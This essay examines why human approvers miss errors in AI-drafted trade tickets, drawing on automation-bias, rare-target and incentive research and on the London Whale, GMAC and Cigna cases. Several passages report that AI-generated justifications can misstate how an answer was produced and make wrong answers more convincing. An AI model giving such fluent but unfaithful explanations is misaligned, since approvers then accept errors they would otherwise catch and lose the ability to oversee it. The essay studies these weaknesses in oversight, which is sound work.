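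Matching answers can also come from different or incomplete work. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) had financial agents repeat decisions in 570 replays. The decisions agreed 94–95% of the time, but the steps behind them, including the data the agents looked up, agreed only 45–52% of the time. In a separate test, deleting the same steps from the records of repeated runs left the measured agreement perfect. If an agent skips the fresh price lookup every time, its tickets will match but all use stale prices.

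A different AI model is a better check than the same one, but its errors aren't independent of the first model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors in a narrower field. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a shared wrong answer.

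Suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI drafts are wrong and a second model, with the same error rate, drafts every ticket again. If its errors were independent, it would be wrong on about one of those 100. If instead it is wrong on half of them, and gives the same wrong value in 60% of those cases, comparing the drafts would miss 30 errors. These joint error rates are invented, and free-text fields allow more ways to be wrong than a multiple-choice question does, which could make matching errors less common. But two models will often misread an ambiguous message in the same way.

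A second model can still catch many errors. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), one model explained another system's predictions and a different model checked the explanations. The best pair blocked 164 of 209 wrong explanations and let the other 45 through. A firm would need to measure its own pair of models on its own tickets.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

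Many systems show a reason beside the answer, but the model generates that reason too, and it may not describe what produced the ticket. An approver might still read that the software "used the client's limit of 98.40 and the current market price" and take this as evidence that it did. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, cite several earlier papers in which stated reasoning failed to match the process behind the answer. Even an accurate account of that process wouldn't replace recomputation, because the price the software used could be stale.

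*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of when explanations help people catch errors. In five experiments, 731 people recruited online had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

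In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes it reduced this overreliance, because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. A written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information, but people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. The maze results overstate how well explanations would work for trade tickets, because every wrong route contained a visible flaw and a wrong ticket often doesn't.

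Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Their table has 29 tasks from published studies. In all five tasks where the explanation made verification possible, the person and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and those three showed it without the explanations too. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, and "enables verification" leaves room for judgement. If their claim holds for trade tickets, a highlighted line in the client's message should help the approver more than a paragraph about how the model read the message.

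Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, came close to testing that comparison. They showed 162 people details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

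| | Full article | Relevant paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Detection rate implied by these averages | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the group that saw the AI explanation was accurate mainly because it accepted nearly everything and most answers were right. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the group caught only about two errors in five. Irons and colleagues confirm that it did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might miss this and conclude that the explanation saved 20 seconds without any drawback.

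Two details limit how far this result applies to trade tickets. The harm appeared with summaries and lists, but accuracy didn't differ between the groups for short facts, which resemble a quantity or an account name. Also, the participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but that AI was prompted to justify the answer. A program built to look for faults might have done better.

Better models may not produce explanations that are easier to check. Zhu and colleagues measured how well a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest. Training one model on human preferences made its wrong answers to school maths problems harder to catch, probably because the justifications became more fluent. Most of these scores came from AI raters. In a small study, 19 students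 judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with other attempts at the same problem, did help.

People also check less when they expect fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this in a mathematical model. In the basic version, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate a worker expects. The approver from the previous section costs €60 an hour, and each error she misses loses €5,000 on average. Suppose every 30 seconds of checking halves her chance of missing an error. If one ticket in 1,000 is wrong, she should check each ticket for about 84 seconds, and she will miss 14% of errors. If she wrongly believes the rate is one in 4,000, she will stop after 24 seconds and miss 58%.

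If the AI improves to one error in 2,000 tickets and she knows it, she should cut the check to 54 seconds. The firm then saves checking time, but about one ticket in 7,000 still gets through wrong, the same as before. This result depends on the halving assumption. With other detection curves, more or fewer errors can get through, but a lower expected error rate always means less checking.

Approvers may also check the wrong things first. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 professional analysts who verified analyses made by AI. The analysts first checked what the tool had done, then checked whether the result made sense when something looked off. A stale price or a company confused with one that has a similar name doesn't look off, so an approver who works this way may never check the data.

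### JPMorgan's 2012 risk model

JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss involved no AI, but it included an expensive failure to recompute a number. In 2012, the bank's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. The office began using a new VaR model that January. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's own report on the loss found a formula error in the spreadsheet that lowered the VaR figure.

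The spreadsheet was meant to measure changes in default rates and correlations by dividing the difference between the new and old values by their average, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the change is 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet's version gives 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 4.8%. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every change came out at half its proper size, which made the market look calmer than it was.

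Anyone who had worked through one row with a calculator would have found this. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, a risk committee approved the model even though the internal group that reviewed it had found that the calculations ran on spreadsheets and were "error prone". Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* adds that nobody had properly checked the formulas, that staff had to update inputs by hand and that some inputs were out of date. CFO also reports that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office.

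The bank went back to its older model in May. Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It's Time to Kill VaR* (2012) quotes a news report that this raised the office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million. The difference reflects the whole change of model, not just the formula error, and a correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. But anyone who approved a trade that spring because it fitted within the VaR limit was relying on a number they couldn't recompute. A careful check of the ticket would not have helped, because the error was in the VaR model. An approver who tests an AI's hedge against a risk figure from the firm's own systems has the same problem. She can trust that figure only as far as somebody has recomputed it by hand, on at least a few cases, before the model went live.

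### Approvers who no longer build tickets

The quick checks in this section depend on experience. Someone who has priced hundreds of forwards knows roughly how large the adjustment should be and which way it goes. If software now prices all of them, she may no longer know in two years.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true fall could be small or large. The 19 doctors were experienced, according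 to Becker's ASC Review's *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills*.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Research on other doctors suggests the opposite, and an editorial about it is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. It is therefore uncertain whether doctors generally lose skill, or how much.

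Trading desks might do worse than the clinics because the Polish doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, whereas an approver may stop building tickets altogether. But copying a quantity from a message is hardly a skill that fades, so any loss would show mainly in pricing and in knowing what looks normal for a client or product. New staff are a bigger worry than experienced traders because they may never build enough tickets to learn these things. No firm appears to have measured this loss of skill and published the result, but a desk could test for it by occasionally giving approvers a client message and a blank ticket and seeing whether they can still fill it in.

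## Why approvers miss errors: automation bias, rare errors and haste

An approver can have the client's message on screen, all the figures she needs and enough time to compare them, and still accept a ticket for €50 million when the client asked for €5 million. Psychologists have studied misses like this for decades, mostly with pilots, airport screeners and students. People rely on a machine that is usually right, become reluctant to object when errors are rare, and skip steps when they are rushed. These causes tend to occur together on a trading desk, because AI that is usually right also makes errors rare, and it may give each approver more tickets to check.

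### Leaning on a machine that is usually right

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

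Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. The aided students also made errors of commission by following wrong instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

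Approvers can make both kinds of error. Accepting a quantity that the client's message contradicts is an error of commission. If the software highlights low-confidence fields and the approver misses a wrong account because it isn't highlighted, that is an error of omission.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap between the two groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But although the students with the aid were poor at catching its mistakes, they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the students without it.

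Too much trust doesn't explain the result very well either. The aid was right about 94% of the time, but the students who used it put its accuracy at about 82% on average and followed it anyway. A firm that surveys its approvers about the AI may therefore hear plenty of scepticism from people who almost never reject a ticket.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The claim about training is a little too strong, because Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in an experiment that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission. So training might get an approver to question what the AI wrote, but she would probably still overlook a problem the AI failed to flag.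 Two-person crews also did no better than people working alone, which suggests that adding a second approver may not help.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be held accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. An approver who insists after a loss that she saw the right quantity on the ticket may sincerely misremember, so a firm shouldn't investigate a missed error by asking her what she checked.

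### Looking without noticing

Someone who accepts a wrong output may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, found signs that people can also look straight at an error without taking it in.

Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Software blurred each image except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, and recorded which parts the student uncovered. One group worked alone. For the other, an industrial robot appeared to inspect the boards first and mark the defects in red, but the researchers had placed the marks themselves. The marks were perfect in the first 240 images, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 had no mark.

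On average, students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects (66%), while students who worked alone found 4.2 (85%). Yet both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each image and spent about 11 seconds on it by the end. Both also said they had worked hard and felt responsible. If approvers behave the same way, a firm can't tell a careful check from an absent-minded one by how long it took or by what the approver says about it.

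The result is tentative because the sample was small and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test. The students who worked alone had also had more practice, having spent over an hour finding defects. The students who followed the robot had seen 240 images in which it missed no defects. Part of their problem may have been that they no longer expected it to miss any.

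Research on human partners gives some support to this reading. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that in earlier experiments, people did not reduce their effort when the first inspector was only moderately reliable, and sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. If approvers treat software like a colleague, they will check less as it becomes more reliable.

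### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that imitated X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed about 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed about 30%, although the images were no harder. Later work found the same pattern in people who do such searches for a living, including new airport screeners (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes it in radiologists and in drivers who have to spot hazards on the road.

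Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, helps to explain why. It treats every ticket as giving the approver some impression of wrongness. Wrong tickets give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, because a correct ticket can be unusual and a wrong one can look ordinary. She queries a ticket when the impression exceeds some threshold. Two numbers then describe her performance:

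sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is the share of correct tickets that the approver queries. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84). Sensitivity measures how well she tells wrong tickets from correct ones, and the criterion measures how much evidence she wants before she objects.

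*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether sensitivity or criterion changes when targets become rare. Each comparison set a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials against one with targets in about half. When targets were rarer, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity barely changed. People could still tell targets from non-targets about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target.

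The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which often means that small studies finding little or no effect went unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. The direction of the effect still seems reliable, and Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction almost regardless of the task.

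A higher threshold for querying tickets is also reasonable from the approver's point of view. A slightly odd ticket deserves a query if one ticket in 20 is wrong, but if only one in 500 is, the same oddity almost always has an innocent explanation, and the trader she interrupts will tell her so.

### Better AI and a weaker approver

At the invented desk with 1,200 tickets a day, the AI at first gets 5% of tickets wrong, and the approver detects 80% of the errors. A better AI then cuts the error rate to 0.2%, and her detection rate falls to 30%. These rates are illustrative, but they are consistent with an approver who is equally good at telling right tickets from wrong ones in both cases (a sensitivity of 2.5) and has only raised her threshold for rejecting a ticket.

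| | AI wrong on 5% of tickets | AI wrong on 0.2% of tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tickets a day | 60 | 2.4 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Errors the approver stops | 48 | 0.7 |
| Escaped errors | 12 | 1.7 |
| Correct tickets she queries | about 55 | about 1.5 |

The escaped errors come from a simple formula:

escaped errors = tickets × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The firm is much better off with the better AI, even though people check it less carefully, because escaped errors fall by 86%. The improvement comes from the AI. The approver used to stop 48 errors a day and now stops about two every three days. If a faulty update from the AI vendor returns the error rate to 5% one morning, an approver who still detects only 30% of errors will let 42 through that day instead of 12.

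A smaller improvement in the AI can fail to reduce escaped errors at all. If the error rate falls only from 5% to 2%, there are 24 wrong tickets a day. If the detection rate also drops to 50%, 12 of them escape, as many as before. If it drops below 50%, more errors escape than before the AI improved.

The count also doesn't measure how much each error costs. Twelve escaped errors at €5,000 each cost €60,000 a day. The remaining 1.7 would cost more in total if they averaged more than about €36,000 each. This could happen if the new AI eliminates typing slips but still uses stale prices or occasionally misreads the currency. The surviving errors may also be harder to recognise, in which case sensitivity falls while the threshold rises.

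Even the weak approver may be worth her wages. She stops about 0.7 errors a day, which saves €3,600 at €5,000 each, while her eight hours cost €480 at €60 an hour. But she could save the firm far more. Her two thresholds in the table are roughly right for someone who considers a missed error six or seven times as bad as a needless query. If a query takes five minutes, it costs the firm about €5, so for the firm a missed error is a thousand times as bad. By that standard she should query about one correct ticket in six even at the low error rate, and she would catch about 94% of the errors. That would mean 200 needless queries and more than 16 hours of work a day, which no desk would accept. Still, the gap between her threshold and the firm's interest is large enough to matter. How the desk treats people who raise queries is part of the question of incentives.

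### How well the rare-error results fit a desk

An error rate of 0.2% is lower than the target rate in nearly all the experiments that Caruso and colleagues could include, most of which had targets in 2–5% of the low-prevalence trials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* provides the nearest evidence, from an airport screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People playing a game may not try very hard, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. The players adjusted to how often each illegal item appeared, as well as to how often illegal items appeared overall. Similarly, an approver may keep finding wrong quantities, which she sees every week, but miss the wrong settlement date that appears twice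 a year.

Laboratory experiments could overstate how often approvers on a real desk miss rare errors, because many of them give feedback. People are told after every trial whether they were right, so they quickly learn that "nothing here" is nearly always the correct answer. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts toward that answer in experiments with this feedback than in those without it. They also cite an experiment in which people compared two photographs of unfamiliar faces, a task arguably closer to approving a ticket than looking for a knife in a bag. People missed mismatches more often when they were rare, but only if they had feedback.

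Most approvers get no such message. They hear nothing after a correct approval, and if they miss an error, another department may find it days later. But when they query a ticket, they get an immediate answer, and if the AI is good, the answer is usually that the ticket was fine. This one-sided feedback seems likely to raise their threshold for querying a ticket, though nobody seems to have studied it on a trading desk.

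Rarer targets are not always missed more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. This is encouraging for the simplest ticket fields, since anyone who looks at both can easily spot a large "SELL" next to a message that says "buy". The rare-error effect may matter more for an unusual price or account, where the approver has to decide whether it is too unusual to approve.

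Where the effect does appear, it is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt that used seven different manipulations, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. On a trading desk, planted errors could supply these bursts, but approvers would also query more correct tickets.

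### What haste adds

On the desk that has under four seconds per ticket at the end of the day, lack of time is enough to make approvers miss errors. Suppose a ticket has six fields, an error is equally likely in each, and the approver notices 90% of the errors in any field she compares with the client's message. She detects 90% of all errors if she has time to compare all six fields, but only 30% if she has time for two. However alert she is, she misses errors in the other four fields unless one happens to catch her eye.

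Some experiments vary how long people have to decide, to test whether haste also makes them rely more on AI advice. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had participants screen X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some of them with advice from an automated system. In the first experiment, the advice came before people inspected the image, and the shorter time made their decisions worse, as it did for people without advice. In the second, people inspected the image before seeing the advice, and the shorter time no longer worsened the decisions of those who had advice.

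A drafted ticket works like the first experiment because the approver sees the AI's answer before she has formed her own, and she may never form one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews this research, describes this as anchoring, meaning that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making theirs. An approver who read the client's message first and noted the side and quantity would be closer to the second experiment, though nobody seems to have tried this with tickets.

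Rieger and Manzey also found that people working with the automated system mostly did worse than the system alone. Time pressure didn't improve the joint result in either experiment, as it might have if it had led people to defer to a reliable system.

Caruso and colleagues found that the rare-error effect was not significantly larger in searches limited to under six seconds than in searches with no time limit. But researchers tend to set short limits for simple images, so the rushed searches may also have been easier. Haste may also cause misses at every error rate, which would lower detection without changing the size of the rare-error effect.

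Some misses are slips of the hand. In experiments, people who press "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start pressing it automatically, and they catch some of their mistakes when they are allowed to correct their last answer. An approver who clicks the approval button 1,200 times a day may make the same slip. A short delay before each ticket is sent would let her call it back, provided the quote lasts through the delay.

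### Wrong advice from language models

Most of this evidence predates language models, whose mistakes come in fluent and plausible prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how such mistakes affect 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had about 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One randomly assigned group saw only correct recommendations, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

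The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the gap on the other three must have been about twice as large. Half of the second group's advice was wrong, so rare errors can't explain the result, and the training evidently didn't protect the physicians. Because there was no group without AI, the trial can't show whether the physicians with the faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

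An approver can often find the right quantity in the client's message, but a physician has no document that contains the right diagnosis. The trial is therefore a better guide to tickets that need judgement, such as a proposed hedge or a trade that may be too big for the fund. For copying errors, the closest match is still the news-article experiment by Irons and colleagues, where an AI's explanation led people to accept more wrong answers.

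Comparable trials with traders, analysts or loan officers appear to be scarce. Software developers are the nearest group that regularly approves AI's actions at work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who use AI agents stop paying close attention to the requests they accept. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A trader could easily assume that a ticket is correct because it is within the firm's limits.

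Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because they ran no new experiment and much of the evidence they cite about AI agents is self-reported. Their point about double roles is more convincing. Someone using an agent wants to finish a task but is also supposed to oversee the agent doing it. A trader who approves her own AI's tickets has both roles.

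### When people overrule good advice

People also err in the other direction, by relying too little on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, because they had seen it make mistakes. This was true even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms where managers could overrule the recommendations of a job test, and found that managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner.

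These findings are compatible with automation bias. A visible mistake can lower trust sharply, and a long run of correct outputs can make the same person complacent again. An approver might query every ticket for a week after an expensive error, then be approving them quickly again by the end of the month.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Working together usually helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually hurt when the AI was better.

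Approving a ticket is a decision, and a good AI will probably copy quantities more accurately than a tired clerk, so adding an approver may lower accuracy. That alone isn't a reason to remove her, as the table for the invented desk shows. At the low error rate, the AI alone gets 2.4 tickets wrong a day. With the approver, 1.7 wrong tickets escape and she queries 1.5 correct ones, which makes 3.2 mistakes a day if both count. But she still saves the firm money, because each of the 0.7 errors she catches a day would have cost thousands of euros, and a needless query takes only a few minutes.

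This depends on unnecessary queries doing little harm. If a quote expires while the trader answers, a needless query can lose the trade. If the approver edits a correct ticket instead of asking about it, she may introduce an error. Experiments in which the person's answer replaces the AI's are a good guide to the effect of such edits, but a poorer guide to a step in which the approver can only accept a ticket or send it back.

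### Trained staff with money at stake

Professionals don't seem to do much better than students on the rare-error effect, even though students in a laboratory have little to lose. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The pilots in the accountability experiment also made automation errors, in an aircraft simulator that was much closer to their daily work than a student's joystick task.

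Financial rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. Rarity still had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted. The larger bonus in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues also helped. Both studies used small payments for each answer, but banks don't pay approvers that way. An approver may lose her job over one terrible ticket but gets no noticeable reward for spending an extra half minute on a correct one.

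Some differences between the workplace and the laboratory probably help approvers catch errors, and others probably hinder them. A gas trader who made the deal two minutes ago remembers the quantity, whereas a student inspecting a circuit board in an experiment has no such memory to rely on. A person who knows the client may also find an order strange before she can say why. But an experiment usually lasts an hour or two, and participants know they are being studied, while an approver does the job for years, often with other work waiting. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people slacken more at work than in a laboratory for this reason.

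A firm can therefore reasonably assume that its approvers are subject to all three effects, but not that their detection rates will match those in the studies. A detection rate of 66% on circuit boards or 27% in an airport game is very weak evidence of how often a particular approver would stop a ticket with the wrong fund on it. Even on one desk, the rate will probably be high for a reversed side, lower for a wrong allocation and lower still for a stale price, and it may be quite different at 10:00 and at 16:45.

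## Why approving is easier than rejecting

Rubber-stamping means approving a ticket without a check that could have led to a rejection. An approver may do this knowingly, because a real check would take a minute and a half and she would get no credit for it. An approver with automation bias, by contrast, may believe that she has checked the ticket.

The two can look the same in a log, but they need different remedies. Putting the client's message beside the ticket may help someone who tries to check but keeps missing errors, but not someone who reads neither. Rubber-stamping doesn't require laziness or bad faith. In the foreclosure case described below, the employee believed he was following company procedure.

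### What a check is worth, and to whom

Suppose that 0.2% of tickets are wrong, that an escaped error costs €20,000 on average and that a proper check catches 70% of errors. The average saving per check is:

0.002 × 0.70 × €20,000 = €28

A 90-second check costs the firm €1.50 and gains it €26.50 on average after that cost, but the approver gets none of this money. Only about one check in 700 stops an error, so on almost every ticket a careful check has the same result as approving without reading.

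She has a reason of her own to check if a missed error might be traced back to her:

approver's gain = error rate × detection rate × chance that a miss is traced to her × what it then costs her

If one missed error in five is traced to the approver, and each traced error costs her the equivalent of €1,000 through a smaller bonus or a bad appraisal, a check is worth €0.28 to her, a hundredth of what it is worth to the firm. The one-in-five rate and the €1,000 are invented, but the chance of being traced may well be low, because a booking error can surface days later, when the trader, the software vendor and perhaps a second approver all share the blame.

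An approver could lose her job over a disastrous ticket, so she has good reason to check very large amounts carefully and only glance at everything else. This benefits the firm less than it benefits her, because automatic blocks already stop many of the very large errors.

Rejecting a ticket has immediate consequences, and the approver bears many of them personally. Suppose she holds the €5 million bond order for ten minutes because the split between the two funds looks odd, and meanwhile the cheapest offer rises from 98.35 to 98.40. The bonds now cost €2,500 more, and the trader knows her delay is the reason. If the ticket was right, she has to explain herself to an annoyed trader and perhaps to the client. She has prevented a loss if the ticket was wrong, but that loss will never appear in anyone's accounts.

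Sometimes approving is also better for the firm. With €2,500 at stake from the delay, a query is worthwhile only if the chance that the ticket is wrong exceeds 12.5%. If the price can't move and the query takes €5 worth of people's time, that threshold falls to one in 4,000. But an approver who dislikes arguments may approve both tickets.

This gap is smaller when the approver bears the loss. A gas trader who books a wrong quantity gets a wrong position in her own book. A private investor who approves a bad order loses his own money, so he has plenty of incentive to check and is more likely to miss an error because he lacks the skill to spot it. The gap is widest for a clerk who approves other people's trades. The firm also has less incentive to catch errors when somebody else bears the loss, for instance when a stale price makes a client overpay and the client never finds out.

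### Ten thousand documents a month at GMAC

In some American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. Courts often decide these cases without live testimony, relying on affidavits, which are sworn statements of who owns the loan and how much the borrower owes. After the housing crash, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, needed people to sign enormous numbers of these affidavits.

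One of these people was Jeffrey Stephan, who led the document team at GMAC Mortgage. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he estimated that his team brought him about 10,000 documents a month, and said it was "tough to say" how long he spent on each. If he worked 21 eight-hour days a month and did nothing else, he had about one minute per document.

By the time of the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), the flow of documents had fallen to about 400 a day. Stephan now estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each summary judgment affidavit, which supports a request to decide a case without a trial. Even at five minutes each, 96 of the affidavits would fill an eight-hour day, leaving no time for the other 300 or so documents. So either these affidavits were a small share of the total or his estimate was too high.

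Stephan testified that he compared the amounts with GMAC's computer system "in general terms" and looked at the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He didn't read every paragraph or check whether the exhibits were attached, although he swore in the affidavit in that case that a true copy of the loan note was attached. Six months earlier, he had agreed that he took the documents at face value because his team had checked them. But his team didn't compare the information with GMAC's system and relied on the outside lawyers who had drafted the documents, and the judge in turn relied on Stephan.

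Stephan testified that his pay didn't depend on how many documents he or his department processed, so a bonus for speed can't explain this. He had three days of training for the role and no written materials. To check everything properly, he would have had to tell his employer that the job couldn't be done at that pace.

The Federal Reserve's April 2011 *Consent Order* with GMAC Mortgage and its parent, Ally Financial, alleged that employees had sworn to knowing the facts personally or having reviewed the records, when in many cases they had done neither. It also alleged that the companies had not added enough staff as foreclosures increased. The companies settled without admitting the allegations. The order required them to have staff workloads reviewed within 90 days and every year after that, and to adjust workloads that were too high.

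Other servicers had the same problem as GMAC. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), written with other regulators, covered 14 servicers with more than two thirds of the market. It found that people who signed affidavits often hadn't checked them, and that the servicers had put speed and cost ahead of accuracy. This finding came mainly from the servicers' own assessments and from interviews with their staff, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

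Yet the borrowers in the roughly 2,800 files that examiners sampled were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers could generally prove their right to foreclose. Where the amounts were wrong, they were typically off by less than $500, and nearly half of these errors went against the borrower. Ally Financial (2011) regretted its "error in processing certain affidavits", but had found no foreclosure on anyone who wasn't in significant default.

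The sample was too small to show how many foreclosures were wrongful, but it helps explain why the practice lasted. Most of the drafts were right about the main point, so signing them unread rarely caused a visible mistake. The examiners found a small number of foreclosures that should have stopped, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or qualified for a trial loan modification. Checking an affidavit's amounts against the computer system might not have revealed either problem. An approver of AI-written tickets could similarly have a long record of correct approvals, which would be very little evidence that she would stop a wrong one.

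### 1.2 seconds a claim at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, in which software compares the treatment on a bill with the diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna doesn't consider medically necessary. A Cigna medical director, who is a doctor, then signs off on the refusal to pay. The draft is a rejection, so accepting the software's answer means denying the patient's claim.

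ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, citing internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 at a time in ten seconds. According to one spreadsheet, a medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, whereas spending a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

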